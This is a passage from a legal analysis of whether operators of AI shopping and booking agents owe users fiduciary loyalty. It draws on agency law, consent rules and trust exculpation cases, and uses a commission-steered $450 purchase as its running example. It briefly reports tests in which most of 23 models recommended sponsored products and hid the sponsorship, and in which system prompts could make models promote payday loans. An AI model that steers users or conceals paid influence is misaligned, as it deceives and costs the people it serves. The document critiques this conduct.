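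The English cases support part of this. Under *Hopcraft*, a company can give an undertaking through its conduct, without a contract, and cannot escape it by saying that it never meant to give one. But Lange is quick to infer a promise of loyalty from an attentive manner, which good sales assistants also have. Lange's second and third signs also mostly measure how far the product encourages trust and dependence, which the UK Supreme Court regards as results of a fiduciary relationship, not its cause. A court would want evidence that the company had offered to set its own interests aside. A friendly tone is weak evidence of that, whereas a message such as "I checked every seller and chose the best one for you" is considerably better.

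The claim that design overrides a disclaimer is harder to defend. Citigroup did far more than a chatbot does to suggest that it was on its client's side, and its denial still worked. Lange's best reply is probably that users normally accept the terms on the first day, while the undertaking, if there is one, builds up over the following months. The UK Supreme Court quotes an Australian partnership case in which the scope of the duty depended on how the partners had dealt with each other as well as on their express agreement. An operator that spends a year acting as someone's loyal buyer may therefore have trouble relying on a denial written before the relationship began.

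If an operator already owes a user loyalty and then updates its terms to deny that duty, it falls within the exception that Jacobson described and needs the user's fully informed consent. A banner announcing the new terms would hardly be enough, so an operator that wants to deny the relationship is much safer doing so at the start.

Lange's paper is moral philosophy and does not present its theory as a basis for lawsuits. It recommends changes inside companies, such as separating the staff who answer for engagement figures from those who design the assistant's behavior. The theory also covers only extended use, so it might not help a first-time user who made the $450 purchase and never came back. Under the legal test, a person can owe loyalty for a single transaction, but there must be clearer evidence of an undertaking than Lange's theory requires.

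### The control objection

Anyone who claims that an operator is a legal agent must address the requirement of control. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, while several companies shape what an AI agent does. Control is spread across the model's weights, the system prompt, the tools, the safety filters and the software that connects them. The user cannot see or change any of these and has no contract with most of the companies. Genasci Smith and colleagues have a similar doubt, which is why they want legislation.

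However, a principal needs only the right to give instructions along the way and to end the relationship, not complete control. A client cannot change a lawyer's training or habits of mind, and the Restatement accepts that no human agent carries out instructions like a machine. The user of a shopping agent has both rights, since they can set a $500 limit, rule out a seller or cancel the task.

A weakness of this reply is that operators can rank their own instructions above the user's. If the user writes "ignore commissions" but the operator instructs the model in the system prompt to prefer sellers that pay commissions, the user has no control over the decision in dispute. The objection then has the odd result that the less control an operator gives its users, the less likely it is to owe them loyalty, even though those users need protection most.

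Control matters much less if the duty comes from an undertaking. The beneficiaries of a trust generally cannot give the trustee orders, but the trustee still owes them loyalty. Mason even describes the other person's exposure to abuse as a normal feature of a fiduciary relationship. So the objection about control is a serious reason not to call the operator an agent, but it does not show that the operator cannot be a fiduciary.

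The user must also determine which company to hold responsible. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, considers several ways of assigning the roles of principal and agent. In its hypothetical example, a literary agency called LitAI uses AI agents to pitch a first-time author's book to publishers. If the author has a legal agent, it is LitAI. A traveler who books through an airline's own AI agent is in a different position because the airline is the seller. The $450 purchase resembles the LitAI example if an independent company offers the agent to shop for the user, and the airline example if the seller provides it.

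Cheong and colleagues also argue that no AI agent can offer undivided loyalty while trainers, hosts and developers all influence it. That objection seems too strong, because a legal duty can cover only some of a company's activities. A model provider's rule against buying weapons, for example, does not prevent the operator from choosing fairly between two sellers of headphones. The paper's own evidence suggests that operators have a good deal of influence over this choice. It cites tests by Wu and others in 2026 in which most of 23 models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Instructions in the system prompt could even lead models to promote payday loans, and operators can leave such instructions out.

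### Consent given in advance

An operator may not need to deny the relationship if the user agrees to the conduct. Section 8.06 of the Restatement explains when a principal's consent makes otherwise disloyal conduct permissible. Its main conditions are:

- The agent acts in good faith when it asks for consent.
- The agent discloses all the material facts that it knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. It can leave out facts that the principal has indicated they already know or do not wish to know.
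- The agent otherwise deals fairly with the principal.
- The consent covers either one particular act or transaction, or a described kind of act or transaction that both sides could expect to come up in the agent's normal work for the principal.

The last condition allows some consent in advance. A user does not have to approve every purchase separately if the operator has described the type of purchase well enough. But a sentence such as "you release us from any duty of loyalty" describes no type of transaction. According to the Restatement's commentary, a broad release like this is unlikely to be enforceable, because the principal cannot make an informed judgment about risks that nobody has described. The agent could later exploit its position in ways the principal could not have foreseen. Laster describes agency and trust law the same way, although Delaware statutes let some types of company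 eliminate the duty altogether.

How much an operator has to disclose also depends on whose consent it needs. Australian law has no exact formula for informed consent, and the Federal Court considered the client's intelligence and experience. Toll's knowledge of investment banking let Citigroup argue that consent was implied. An operator with millions of users has to write its disclosure for people who have never thought about how shopping software makes money.

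Even a clear notice can fail if it comes too early. Writing about assistants that flatter their users, Lange observes that a warning at sign-up tends not to help, because people forget it or assume the current conversation is an exception. The same is probably true of notices about commissions. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that disclosure works only if people have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike the terms. A careful reader still cannot tell what a commission costs them without seeing the offers the assistant rejected.

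Operators that work for both sides of a sale have additional duties. Under section 8.06, an agent with two principals in the same transaction has to tell each about the other, disclose the facts that would reasonably affect their judgment, and deal fairly with both. A company that runs a shopping agent for buyers and a sales agent for merchants could be in this position if it is the legal agent of both.

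### Two notices for the $450 purchase

Suppose first that the operator's terms include the sentence "We may earn commissions from some sellers." The user learns from this that commissions exist, but not that this seller is paying a $20 commission, that the commission affects which offer the agent picks, or that the same item is available for $425. Most people would change their minds about the purchase if they knew the last two facts. The sentence is no better than the vague warning that the UK Supreme Court found inadequate in *Hopcraft*, so if the operator owes loyalty, the purchase is still a breach.

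Now suppose that before paying, the agent shows the user this message: "Seller A charges $425. Seller B charges $450 and pays us $20. Which would you like?" A user who picks Seller B has given informed consent to a specific transaction. They might want faster delivery or an easier return. Few would pick Seller B without such a reason, since even if the operator passed on the entire $20, they would be $5 worse off than with Seller A. An operator that gives this notice will seldom earn the commission by steering users, which suggests that the notice contains the facts that matter.

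Asking the user every time would defeat much of the purpose of an agent, so operators could instead seek a standing permission with limits, such as "When two offers for the same item are within 5% of each other, the agent may choose the seller that pays us, and your receipt will show both prices and our commission." This permission describes a type of transaction and caps the extra cost to the user. It would not cover the $450 purchase, because 5% above $425 is $446.25. Whether it would satisfy section 8.06 in other cases depends on how clearly the operator presents it. A setting the user turns on is much better evidence of consent than a line in the terms.

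The operator could also stop commissions from influencing which seller the agent chooses. If the agent buys from the cheapest suitable seller and collects a $20 commission only if that seller offers one, the user loses nothing. A fiduciary still needs consent to keep the money, because the rule against unauthorized profit applies even when the choice was good. But this consent is far easier to get, since the operator doesn't have to explain a higher price.

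A well-drafted denial would spare the operator these problems. If it never owed loyalty, it doesn't need consent to the commission, and its vague sentence about earning commissions does no harm. An operator that wants to keep its commissions therefore has a strong reason to deny the relationship, unless its own advertising would undermine the denial.

### When the marketing and the terms conflict

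An operator might advertise an agent that "works only for you", while its terms state that it provides a software tool and is nobody's agent or fiduciary. The advertisement would contain the express assurance that was missing in *Hopcraft*, and the terms would contain the denial that succeeded in *Citigroup*. None of the four courts had to decide which prevails when both are present.

The operator would argue that the contract is the best evidence of what it agreed to do. It could add that people expect advertisements to exaggerate. *Hopcraft* gives the operator some support. One customer, Mr. Johnson, had received documents stating that the dealer would recommend the finance product that "best meets your individual requirements", yet the court held that the dealer owed him no loyalty. He had not read the documents, so he could hardly have relied on them, but their wording resembles much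 AI marketing.

The user would reply that the undertaking does not have to be in the contract. The UK Supreme Court tells judges to consider unilateral undertakings and the wider transaction along with the terms. An "entire agreement" clause like OpenAI's may keep an advertisement out of the contract, but the company still made the statement and users still acted on it. The court also cites an old judgment in which Lord Justice Bowen held that a person who wrongly assumes the role of trustee should be no better off than a real one. A user could argue that a company that poses as a loyal agent to win customers deserves the same treatment.

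Mr. Johnson's case also suggests that a court might have little sympathy for an operator that advertises loyalty prominently and denies it in the small print. He won on a separate ground, a consumer credit statute that protects borrowers from unfair relationships with lenders. The commission was 25% of the sum he borrowed, and the documents hid a commercial tie between the dealer and the lender. The lender pointed out that he had read none of the documents, but the court considered him commercially unsophisticated and doubted that a lender could reasonably expect such a customer to read and understand the detail. The court was ruling on fairness under the statute, so the case does not decide whether a denial of loyalty is effective.

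The result probably depends on how specific each statement is. A clear denial of fiduciary duty probably overrides a slogan such as "on your side", which could mean almost anything. "We never take money from sellers" is much harder to cancel, because a company can decline to be a fiduciary and still promise to refuse commissions.

Even if the operator successfully denied owing a fiduciary duty, the user would therefore keep some claims. If the promise to refuse commissions was part of the contract, the user could sue for the $25 they overpaid. They would lose the remedies that depend on a fiduciary relationship, including the claim to the operator's $20 and the bribery claim against the seller. The UK Supreme Court held that a purely contractual duty to give disinterested advice is not enough for bribery. The user could also complain under consumer law that the advertisement itself was misleading,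 without having to prove that the operator was a fiduciary. The regulator in *Citigroup* also alleged misleading conduct, but it based that claim on the fiduciary relationship, so it failed along with the fiduciary claim.

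## Excluding liability for breach under trust law

An operator that accepts the full duty of loyalty can still use an exculpation clause to avoid liability for breaching it. Trustees have relied on such clauses since at least the nineteenth century. English courts allow a trustee to exclude nearly all liability, including for gross negligence, but not liability for dishonesty.

### *Armitage v Nurse*

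The English rule comes from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Armitage v Nurse* (1997). In 1984, when Paula Armitage was 17, a court-approved rearrangement divided a family trust between her and her mother. Her mother received land and £230,000 outright. Trustees held the rest of the land and £30,000 for Paula, who would get the capital at 40. They hired a family company to farm Paula's land. Her mother and grandmother were the company's only directors and shareholders.

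In 1987 the trustees sold Paula's land for £299,000, £175,000 less than its valuation three years earlier. Her mother's land had risen in value over the same period. Paula complained that the trustees should not have appointed the company, had failed to supervise it, and had never asked why her land had lost so much value. She also said they had charged too little interest on the £200,000 of her money that they used to pay off a bank's charge on her mother's house.

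Clause 15 of the trust deed was an obstacle to her claim. It began, "No Trustee shall be liable for any loss or damage", and excepted only loss or damage caused by the trustee's "own actual fraud". The court had to decide what actual fraud meant, and whether a trust deed could validly exclude liability for everything else.

Lord Justice Millett held that actual fraud meant dishonesty. A dishonest trustee must at least intend to do something either knowing that it is against the beneficiaries' interests or "being recklessly indifferent whether it is contrary to their interests or not". A trustee who deliberately favors an outsider at the beneficiaries' expense is as dishonest as one who takes the money. But a deliberate breach is not always dishonest, so the clause still protects a trustee who knowingly makes a forbidden investment in the honest belief that it will help the beneficiaries.

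Paula argued that a clause this wide was void. Millett accepted that every trust has an "irreducible core of obligations" that beneficiaries can enforce, because without enforceable rights there is no trust. But he limited the core to the duty to perform the trust honestly and in good faith for the benefit of the beneficiaries, and held that it did not include the duties of skill, care, prudence and diligence.

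He pointed out that no English or Scottish court had ever rejected a clause of this kind as inconsistent with a trust, and that contracts had long been able to exclude liability for negligence. He saw no reason to treat trust deeds differently. He also did not think the line should be drawn at gross negligence, because English lawyers regard it as a worse degree of ordinary negligence, whereas dishonesty is a different kind of wrong. Clause 15 therefore protected the trustees however "indolent, imprudent, lacking in diligence, negligent or wilful" they had been. Paula's written case alleged carelessness but not dishonesty, so she lost on this question.

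If the rule applied to an operator, a clause could leave the user in the wrong-dates trip with the whole $3,000 loss, even if the operator had released its booking agent without checking that the agent could read a calendar.

### What the clause leaves open

Clause 15 excluded liability for "loss or damage", and Millett pointed out that some claims are for neither. Suppose one of the trustees had bought Paula's land from the others at or above a fair price. She could have had the sale set aside despite the clause, because she would have been asking for her property back. The clause would have protected the other trustees from liability for any loss, provided they had honestly believed the sale was in her interest.

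The High Court of Justice applied this reasoning in *Caldicott v Richards* (2020). Pamela Pearson, a trustee of a family trust, bought 15% of a holiday-park company from the trust for £204,660. The sale funded a £200,000 loan that her brother wanted for a new business. He, his wife and his son signed letters of consent, but they did not know that the trust would have only two years to buy the shares back. The will said that no trustee would be "personally liable" without bad faith, and nobody accused Pearson of bad faith. Mrs. Justice Falk still ordered her to return the shares for the price she had paid, once the family had repaid the loan.

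The clause did save Pearson from handing over £99,480 in dividends. Falk held that "personally liable" covered any payment from a trustee's own pocket, whether to compensate for a loss or to give up a profit. It did not cover returning the shares because, once the court undid the sale, they had never really been Pearson's. Falk would have let Pearson keep the dividends even without the clause, since the family had agreed that Pearson would receive them while the loan was outstanding.

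A beneficiary who does not ask to undo the transaction is in a much weaker position, as the Court of Appeal's decision in *Barnsley v Noble* (2016) shows. Philip Noble was an executor of his brother Michael's will. He and Michael's widow, Gillian, agreed to split the family's businesses. His side took the amusement arcades and bingo halls, and hers took the property. The companies on Philip's side had claims for tax refunds, which advisers had put at about £30 million in October 2008. Within five months of the split in March 2009, the business had submitted further claims for more than £100 million. Gillian and a fellow executor felt that Philip had misled them, and they sued him for compensation without asking to reverse the split.

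Michael's will excused trustees from liability for loss except in cases of "wilful and individual fraud or wrongdoing". According to WTLR's *Barnsley & ors v Noble* (2016), a law report, the court saw no reason to treat a breach of the rule against self-dealing differently from any other breach, so the clause covered it. Maitland Chambers' *Barnsley v Noble* (2016) adds that "wilful" wrongdoing required Philip to know that he was doing wrong. He had not deliberately withheld information he knew he should disclose, so he was not liable.

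Millett's point therefore still holds after *Barnsley*, but only for someone who can still undo the deal and wants to. After *Barnsley*, it is hard to maintain his passing suggestion that a clause about loss or damage might not cover a claim for compensation over self-dealing.

If an operator that owed loyalty sold its own goods to a user without the user's informed consent, the user could undo the purchase, returning the item and recovering the price even if it was fair. In the $450 purchase the seller is another company, so this right gives the user nothing to reclaim from the operator. The amounts still at issue are the user's $25 loss and the operator's $20 commission. An exculpation clause plainly covers the $25 unless the operator was dishonest.

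Whether an exclusion clause also covers the $20 commission may depend on its wording. The earlier sample clause, "We are not liable for any loss caused by the agent", arguably leaves the operator open to a claim for the commission, because the commission is a gain to the operator rather than a loss to the user. A clause stating that the operator "is not liable for any breach of duty" would be more likely to protect the operator, given the result in *Caldicott*. *Trustee exculpation*, a 2014 paper by the English barristers Cohen and Seymour, argues that no clause should let a trustee keep unauthorized profits, either because this would be against public policy or because knowingly using the clause in this way would be dishonest. *Caldicott* reached the opposite result on dividends, but Pearson's family knew about them. An operator that keeps a commission it has hidden from users has a much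 weaker case.

A trustee can also lose the clause's protection by relying on it in advance. Millett agreed with a remark by the trustees' own lawyer that a trustee who used the clause "to justify what he proposed to do" would be acting recklessly, and so could not rely on it afterward. Cohen and Seymour read this narrowly, arguing that trustees do not lose protection merely by knowing about the clause, and that the remark applies to those who do not honestly believe they are helping the beneficiaries. That must be right for operators, since they all know their own terms. But if a manager wrote, "This ranking will cost users money, but our terms cover us," the message would be strong evidence that the terms do not protect the operator.

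### Gross negligence in Guernsey and Jersey

Guernsey and Jersey, two self-governing islands in the English Channel with large trust industries, set a higher minimum by not allowing a trust deed to excuse a trustee's gross negligence. Jersey introduced this rule in 1989. Guernsey's law, which came into force the same year, at first banned only clauses excusing fraud or wilful misconduct. An amendment that took effect in February 1991 added gross negligence.

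This delay led to *Spread Trustee Company Ltd v Hutcheson* (2011). The beneficiaries of two trusts claimed £53.5 million from a professional trustee company, alleging that it had been grossly negligent in its investment policy and had failed to investigate earlier trustees' breaches. *The irreducible core of a Guernsey trust* (Clarry, 2014) adds that nobody had reviewed the trusts' shares as they lost most of their value. The trust deeds excused everything except wilful fraud or wrongdoing, and much of the alleged neglect happened before the amendment.

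The Privy Council held by three to two that the clause was valid for that earlier period. Shearman and Pearce explain in *Exempting a Trustee for Gross Negligence* that the majority thought a Guernsey court would have followed English law and reached the same conclusion as Millett. Lord Kerr, dissenting, wrote that excusing gross negligence was "wholly destructive of the essential feature of the relationship" between trustee and beneficiary. Lady Hale, also dissenting, pointed out that the UK Supreme Court had never considered *Armitage*.

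The case makes the English rule look less secure than its wide use suggests. By Clarry's count, six of the nine judges who considered the question across three courts sided with the beneficiaries. Shearman and Pearce note that all but one of the Privy Council judges also rejected Millett's reading of a series of old Scottish cases. Millett had treated them as decisions about the wording of particular clauses, but those judges accepted that Scottish law forbids excusing gross negligence. Even so, Cohen and Seymour expect the UK Supreme Court to follow *Armitage*.

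A ban on excusing gross negligence would help some users like the traveler whose agent got the dates wrong. A single misread date by a well-tested agent looks like ordinary negligence, which a clause can excuse even in Guernsey. But if the operator had received thousands of complaints about wrong dates and still had not made the agent confirm dates before paying, a court could well find gross negligence.

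### The American rule on clauses that trustees write

Section 1008 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that many US states have adopted, covers exculpation. Under the version in the Illinois General Assembly's *Exculpation of trustee*, a term cannot protect a trustee who acted in bad faith or with "reckless indifference" to the beneficiaries' interests or the trust's purposes. This is close to the English minimum, because Millett's definition of dishonesty also includes reckless indifference. According to the ACTEC Foundation's *Uses of Exculpatory Clauses in Wills and Trusts*, a trust deed cannot remove this limit.

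Section 1008 differs more from English law in how it treats a clause that the trustee drafted or had someone else draft. The clause is invalid unless the trustee proves that it is fair in the circumstances and that the settlor, the person who sets up the trust, received adequate notice of the clause and its contents. This applies even when the breach was honest. If the same rule applied to operators, the wrong-dates traveler could recover the $3,000 without showing that anyone had been reckless, unless the operator proved that its clause was fair and that the user had received adequate notice of it.

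The Texas Property Code's *Exculpation of Trustee* bars terms that excuse an intentional breach too, so a clause there seems unable to protect the well-meaning trustee who knowingly makes a forbidden investment. The section also bars terms that excuse liability for "any profit derived by the trustee from a breach of trust", so the operator in the $450 purchase could not use a clause to keep its $20.

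The Uniform Trust Code may lead to the same result for a different reason. Under the text and commentary published by the Kansas Judicial Council, a trustee is accountable for any profit from running the trust, apart from ordinary pay, even if the trustee breached no duty. The commentary's typical example is a commission from a third party. Section 1008 concerns clauses that excuse liability for breach, so a clause that excuses only that liability arguably would not affect the duty to account for profits.

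### Removing the duty to supervise

A trust deed can avoid these limits on excusing a breach by removing the duty instead. When a trust owns a controlling share of a company, the trustee must normally keep informed about the business and intervene if the directors are about to do something too risky. Courts call this the Bartlett duty, after a 1980 case against a bank. Deeds often remove it with an "anti-Bartlett clause", which requires the trustee to leave the company to its managers.

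The Hong Kong courts tested such a clause in *Zhang Hong Li v DBS Bank* (2019). The trust owned an investment company, and one of the people suing had been managing its investments. Two lower courts found that the trustee still had a "high-level supervisory duty" to step in when no reasonable trustee would have stood by. The Court of Final Appeal rejected this duty as ill-defined and outside the bargain between settlor and trustee, according to *Bullion in an unlocked room*, an article by the English law firm Farrer & Co. *Anti-Bartlett clause upheld* (2019), by the law firm Carey Olsen, notes that the court thought the issue important enough to deliver its judgment even though the parties had settled two weeks earlier.

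Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2020), which acted for the winning side, explains that a duty to question and disapprove the investments would have contradicted the clauses. The clauses made an exception only for actual knowledge of dishonesty, which the trustee did not have. Jersey law governed the trust, so the deed could not have excused gross negligence. This did not help the family, because the trustee had no duty to supervise and so was not negligent in failing to do so.

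Operators use similar language when they make users responsible for supervising an agent and checking its work. The comparison is reasonable for the wrong-dates trip if the user sees the dates before the agent pays. The manager in *Zhang* had real control over the investments, and a user who can review a booking also has some control. But a user cannot supervise a ranking system they never see, and a clause about supervision would not permit the operator to put its own commission first.

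### Applying the rules to the two examples

The table below assumes that the operator owes the duties of a trustee and has written the widest exculpation clause it can.

| Rule | Wrong-dates trip | $450 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| England | The clause works, however careless the operator was | The clause fails if the operator knew, or did not care, that the choice was against the user's interests |
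| Guernsey and Jersey | The clause fails only if the carelessness was gross | The clause fails if the steering was deliberate |
| Uniform Trust Code, section 1008 | The clause works for an honest mistake, but only if the operator proves that it was fair and properly communicated | The clause fails if there was bad faith or reckless indifference |
| Texas | The clause works for an honest mistake | The clause fails if the breach was intentional, and cannot protect the $20 in any case |

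The operator's best defense of the $450 purchase is that it acted in good faith. It could say that commissions pay for a service users would otherwise have to buy, and that it honestly believed users were better off overall. Millett's definition allows this argument, because a deliberate breach is not dishonest if the trustee sincerely means to help.

But a sincere belief may not be enough. Farrer & Co describe a later English case, *Walker v Stones*, in which the Court of Appeal held that a solicitor acting as trustee could not rely on a belief that no reasonable solicitor-trustee could have held. An operator would also have trouble claiming that it honestly thought the arrangement was good for users if it had calculated the effect on them. Across a million purchases, users overpay by $25 million and the operator earns $20 million, so even if the operator spent all of its commission on the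 service, users as a group would pay more than they got back.

### Is honesty enough for paid professionals?

*Armitage* worried many lawyers. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, began an inquiry because increasingly wide clauses seemed to leave beneficiaries with no effective claim against trustees, according to CMS Law-Now's *Law Commission seeks to rein in professional trustees* (2003). Millett had acknowledged that many people thought the clauses had gone too far. He noted that trustees who charge for their work would not dream of excluding liability for ordinary negligence in the rest of their professional practice. But he thought any change should come from Parliament.

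The Law Commission eventually decided against legislation. According to its project page, *Trustee Exemption Clauses*, it received 118 responses to its consultation and in July 2006 recommended a rule of practice for professional bodies to enforce. Under the rule, a paid trustee must take reasonable steps to make sure the settlor understands the meaning and effect of any clause excluding or limiting liability for negligence before including it. The government accepted the recommendation in 2010, and bodies representing solicitors, accountants and trust specialists adopted versions of the rule.

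A main reason for not legislating was that trustees could easily avoid a ban. Cohen and Seymour explain that trustees who could no longer exclude liability for breaking a duty of care would probably exclude the duty itself. The result in *Zhang* suggests this concern was justified. Other arguments against legislating were that trusts vary too much for a single rule, and that trustees caught between feuding relatives need protection from constant litigation.

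Critics thought the outcome too weak. David Laverick, then the UK's pensions ombudsman, called it "quite wrong" that the Law Commission had not stopped professional trustees from benefiting from these clauses, as reported in Professional Pensions' *Ombudsman calls trustee clauses*. Cohen and Seymour think settlors should normally refuse to excuse a paid trustee's negligence, though they accept that professionals might decline to manage small funds without such a clause. They add that since 1995 UK law has barred pension trustees from excluding liability for negligent investment, without causing practical difficulties. Some settlors already treat professional trustees differently from relatives. The clause in *Barnsley*, for example, did not protect trustees who charged for professional services and performed them badly.

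Operators are more like paid trustees than like a relative who serves as trustee for free. They run a business, choose how much to spend on testing, and could build the cost of some mistakes into their prices. A rule that only requires an explanation of the clause would help their users less than it helps settlors. A solicitor can explain the clause to a client in person and answer questions, but an operator has to explain it to millions of people who want to finish signing up.

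### Whose honesty counts when software acts?

A test of honesty depends on what someone knew and intended, and a shopping agent has no state of mind of the kind Millett had in view. If a court looked only at the software, it could never find dishonesty, and an operator would be less exposed to liability if it cheated users through a program than through an employee. The more sensible approach is to treat the program as the operator's instrument, as DeMott does, and to examine what the people behind it knew and intended, including whoever negotiated the commission, wrote the system prompt, approved the ranking or read the complaints. The trust cases all concern human decisions, so it is uncertain how courts would apply them to an AI agent.

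The $450 purchase is relatively simple because the operator made the deal with the seller and designed the agent to act on it. If the people responsible knew that the agent would choose the seller even when it charged more, it doesn't matter that no human approved the individual purchase.

It is harder to tell whether the clause protects the operator when no one person there knows all the facts. The sales team might know about the commission, while the engineers know only that the ranking includes a "partner score". Nobody might have checked whether users pay more as a result. *Armitage* suggests that the operator would keep its protection. Millett held that alleging someone "knew or ought to have known" a fact does not clearly allege that they actually knew it, and so cannot support a finding of fraud. If the company should have worked out the facts but did not, that is evidence of negligence,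 which the clause excuses.

Clause 15 made an exception only for a trustee's "own" fraud, so one trustee's dishonesty did not make the others liable. If a model provider secretly trained its model to favor certain sellers, an operator that innocently used the model could still rely on a similar clause. The user would have to pursue the provider, with which they may have no contract.

The dispute will often be about what the operator did once it had evidence of steering. The closest case is *Credit Suisse Trust v Ivanishvili* (2024), from Singapore, which Farrer & Co discuss in detail. Bidzina Ivanishvili had placed more than $1 billion in a trust. A banker at an affiliated company took about $79 million from it and made bad investments with much of the rest. The trustee knew that large sums were leaving without its authorization, but it accepted the bank's explanations and did not tell the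 beneficiaries. An employee's internal email warned against causing trouble. The trial judge ordered the trustee to pay $742 million. The appeal court agreed that the trustee had broken its duty of good faith as well as its duty to keep the assets safe.

The appeal court gave the example of a trustee who negligently leaves gold bullion in an unlocked room. Watching a stranger then carry the gold away is "nothing short of disloyal", because the trustee knows that the trust will suffer unless someone acts. The trust deed in *Ivanishvili* contained an anti-Bartlett clause much like the one in *Zhang*, but the clause did not protect a trustee that knew of dishonesty.

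Suppose an analyst finds that an operator's agent regularly picks sellers that pay commission when the same items are cheaper elsewhere. The analyst reports this to the head of product, who leaves the ranking alone because commission revenue is growing. From then on, the operator looks much like the trustee who watches the bullion leave. Its failure to act would probably amount to reckless indifference, in which case the clause would not cover later purchases. The clause might still cover earlier purchases if the steering was accidental and nobody had noticed it.

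An operator that tried to fix the problem and failed would be in a better position. The Singapore court asked whether the trustee should have acted, not whether it achieved a particular result. The same distinction could apply to the wrong-dates trip. A company that knows about repeated errors might honestly decide that an extra confirmation screen would annoy more people than it helped. That decision could be careless, but it is not dishonest. A company that ignored the errors because its terms made users bear the cost would be using the clause to justify its conduct and, on Millett's reasoning, would lose the clause's protection.

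These rules could encourage operators not to look for problems. Farrer & Co see a similar risk in trusts, where a trustee with no duty to investigate a company is unlikely to discover fraud inside it. The law partly addresses this by treating deliberate ignorance as dishonest, so an operator that canceled an audit because it expected bad results could not safely claim ignorance. An operator that never thought of doing an audit probably could, although it would have served its users no better.

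### Where the comparison with trusts fails

English law's tolerance of exculpation clauses makes most sense when someone other than the trustee has chosen the terms. A settlor giving property away may accept a wide clause to get a particular trustee, and the beneficiaries receive the gift on those terms. In *Armitage*, senior lawyers drafted the deed, another lawyer advised on Paula's behalf, and the High Court approved it. Millett described the argument that such a clause could be contrary to public policy as "a bold submission".

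None of this is true of an operator's terms. The operator writes the clause to protect itself, and the user supplies the money at risk. Nobody independent advises the user or approves the wording. Cohen and Seymour observe that even in trusts, the argument from the settlor's freedom is weak when professional trustees offer take-it-or-leave-it terms. That argument is weaker still for software that people sign up for in a minute.

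Trustees sometimes write their own clauses, and those cases are a better guide. In *Bogg v Raper*, a solicitor drafted a will that made him a trustee and protected him from liability. Millett held that the protection was not an improper benefit, and that a solicitor may tell a client that he will not serve without it. But according to Mondaq, Millett added that the clause's validity would depend on whether the client had received proper advice about its effect. According to Cohen and Seymour, a solicitor cannot rely on the clause if he inserts it without mentioning it, knowing that the client does not realize what it does.

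Section 1008 goes further by making the trustee prove both fairness and communication, and it would be a better rule to apply to operators than the one in *Armitage*. A sign-up message that read "If the agent loses your money because we were careless, we will not repay you" would probably be clear enough. A paragraph in capital letters near the end of the terms probably would not, particularly if the operator had advertised the agent as being on the user's side.

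Whether an exclusion is fair would depend more on the kind of breach. An operator could reasonably argue that excluding liability for honest mistakes is fair when the service is free and the user can check each booking before the agent pays. It is hard to think of a similar argument for excluding liability for a commission that the operator hid from the user.

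## Waivers in company law and investment advice

English judges have largely decided how much liability a trustee can exclude. In the United States, legislatures have passed statutes on similar questions for companies, investment advisers and pension funds, and these statutes differ widely. Delaware lets the members of some businesses remove fiduciary duties entirely, whereas federal law can penalize an investment adviser for a clause that merely leads clients to think they have waived a claim.

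### Two kinds of Delaware company

The owners of a limited liability company set most of its rules in a private agreement. Under Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act*, that agreement can expand, restrict or eliminate the duties of the people who run the business, including their fiduciary duties. It can also remove liability for breaking any duties that remain. *Elimination of Fiduciary Duties* (Gold, 2006) describes fiduciary duties in these companies as default terms, which apply unless the parties opt out.

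The members cannot remove the "implied contractual covenant of good faith and fair dealing", a promise that Delaware courts read into every contract. This covenant protects people much less than the honesty that English trustees must always show, though the two sound similar. Morris James' *Chancery Rejects Attempt to Disguise Breach of Fiduciary Duty Claim* (2025) explains that a fiduciary has to deal fairly with the company and its members, while a party to a contract only has to act in good faith toward the contract's terms and purpose. A party who acts selfishly does not breach the covenant if the terms allow it. According to Laster, Delaware's courts have enforced an agreement that let the manager of a partnership consider "only such interests and factors as it desires". He also calls a breach of the implied covenant "wickedly difficult" to prove.

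If these rules applied to the shopping agent, one sentence in the operator's terms, such as "When choosing a seller, we may consider our own interests," would probably defeat any complaint about the $450 purchase. The user could rely on the implied covenant only on a point the contract did not address.

The Delaware LLC statute allows waivers only of duties owed to the company, its members and managers, and anyone else bound by the LLC agreement. An operator that is a Delaware LLC can therefore free its managers from duties to its investors, but the statute does not let it waive duties to its customers.

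Delaware is stricter with corporations. In 1986, when directors were struggling to get liability insurance, it began to let a corporation's charter remove their personal liability for money damages. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lists what a charter may not excuse:

- any breach of the duty of loyalty;
- conduct that is not in good faith, or that involves intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law;
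- a director's liability for certain unlawful payments to stockholders;
- any transaction from which the director or officer derived an improper personal benefit.

In practice, a charter can excuse directors only for carelessness. Mintz's *Elimination of the Duty of Care In Delaware* (2022) reports that the legislature extended this protection to certain officers from August 1, 2022. Officers get less protection than directors because they remain liable for claims that belong to the corporation itself. A charter provision cannot excuse anything that happened before it took effect.

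If operators had the same protection, the wrong-dates traveler would bear the $3,000 loss even if the operator had been reckless. In company cases, Delaware judges define gross negligence so strictly that it includes recklessness, and they treat both as breaches of care. But they treat consciously disregarding one's responsibilities as bad faith, which is a breach of loyalty. An operator that knew its agent kept misreading dates and chose to do nothing would probably have acted in bad faith. The $450 purchase would be an easier case, because the $20 commission is the kind of personal benefit that a charter cannot excuse.

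There is a reasonable case for excusing careless directors. Investors want them to take business risks, and one bad decision about a large company could cost far more than a director will ever earn. But this argument is about individuals. A corporation that sells booking software can spread the cost of its mistakes across its customers, and the charter provision was not meant to protect it from their claims.

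Delaware corporations have some freedom to adjust the duty of loyalty. For example, a board can renounce the company's interest in specified types of business opportunity so that a director can pursue them without breaching a duty. Laster sees a parallel with the advance consent that agency law allows, since both require the parties to describe what they are permitting. Disclosing a conflict does not by itself waive the duty. In *Delman v. GigAcquisitions3*, a 2023 Delaware case that Laster discusses, the defendants argued that the stockholders could not complain about conflicts of interest that the company had revealed before they invested. Vice Chancellor Will rejected the argument. The stockholders had bought the shares knowing about the conflicts, but they had not given up their right to loyal directors.

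That reasoning would help a user whose operator disclosed in its terms that it earns commissions. Operators tend to treat continued use of a product as agreement to whatever the terms disclose. Delaware law does not treat buying a share as agreement to whatever the company's documents disclose, even though investors have more reason than shoppers to read such documents.

### Promises not to sue

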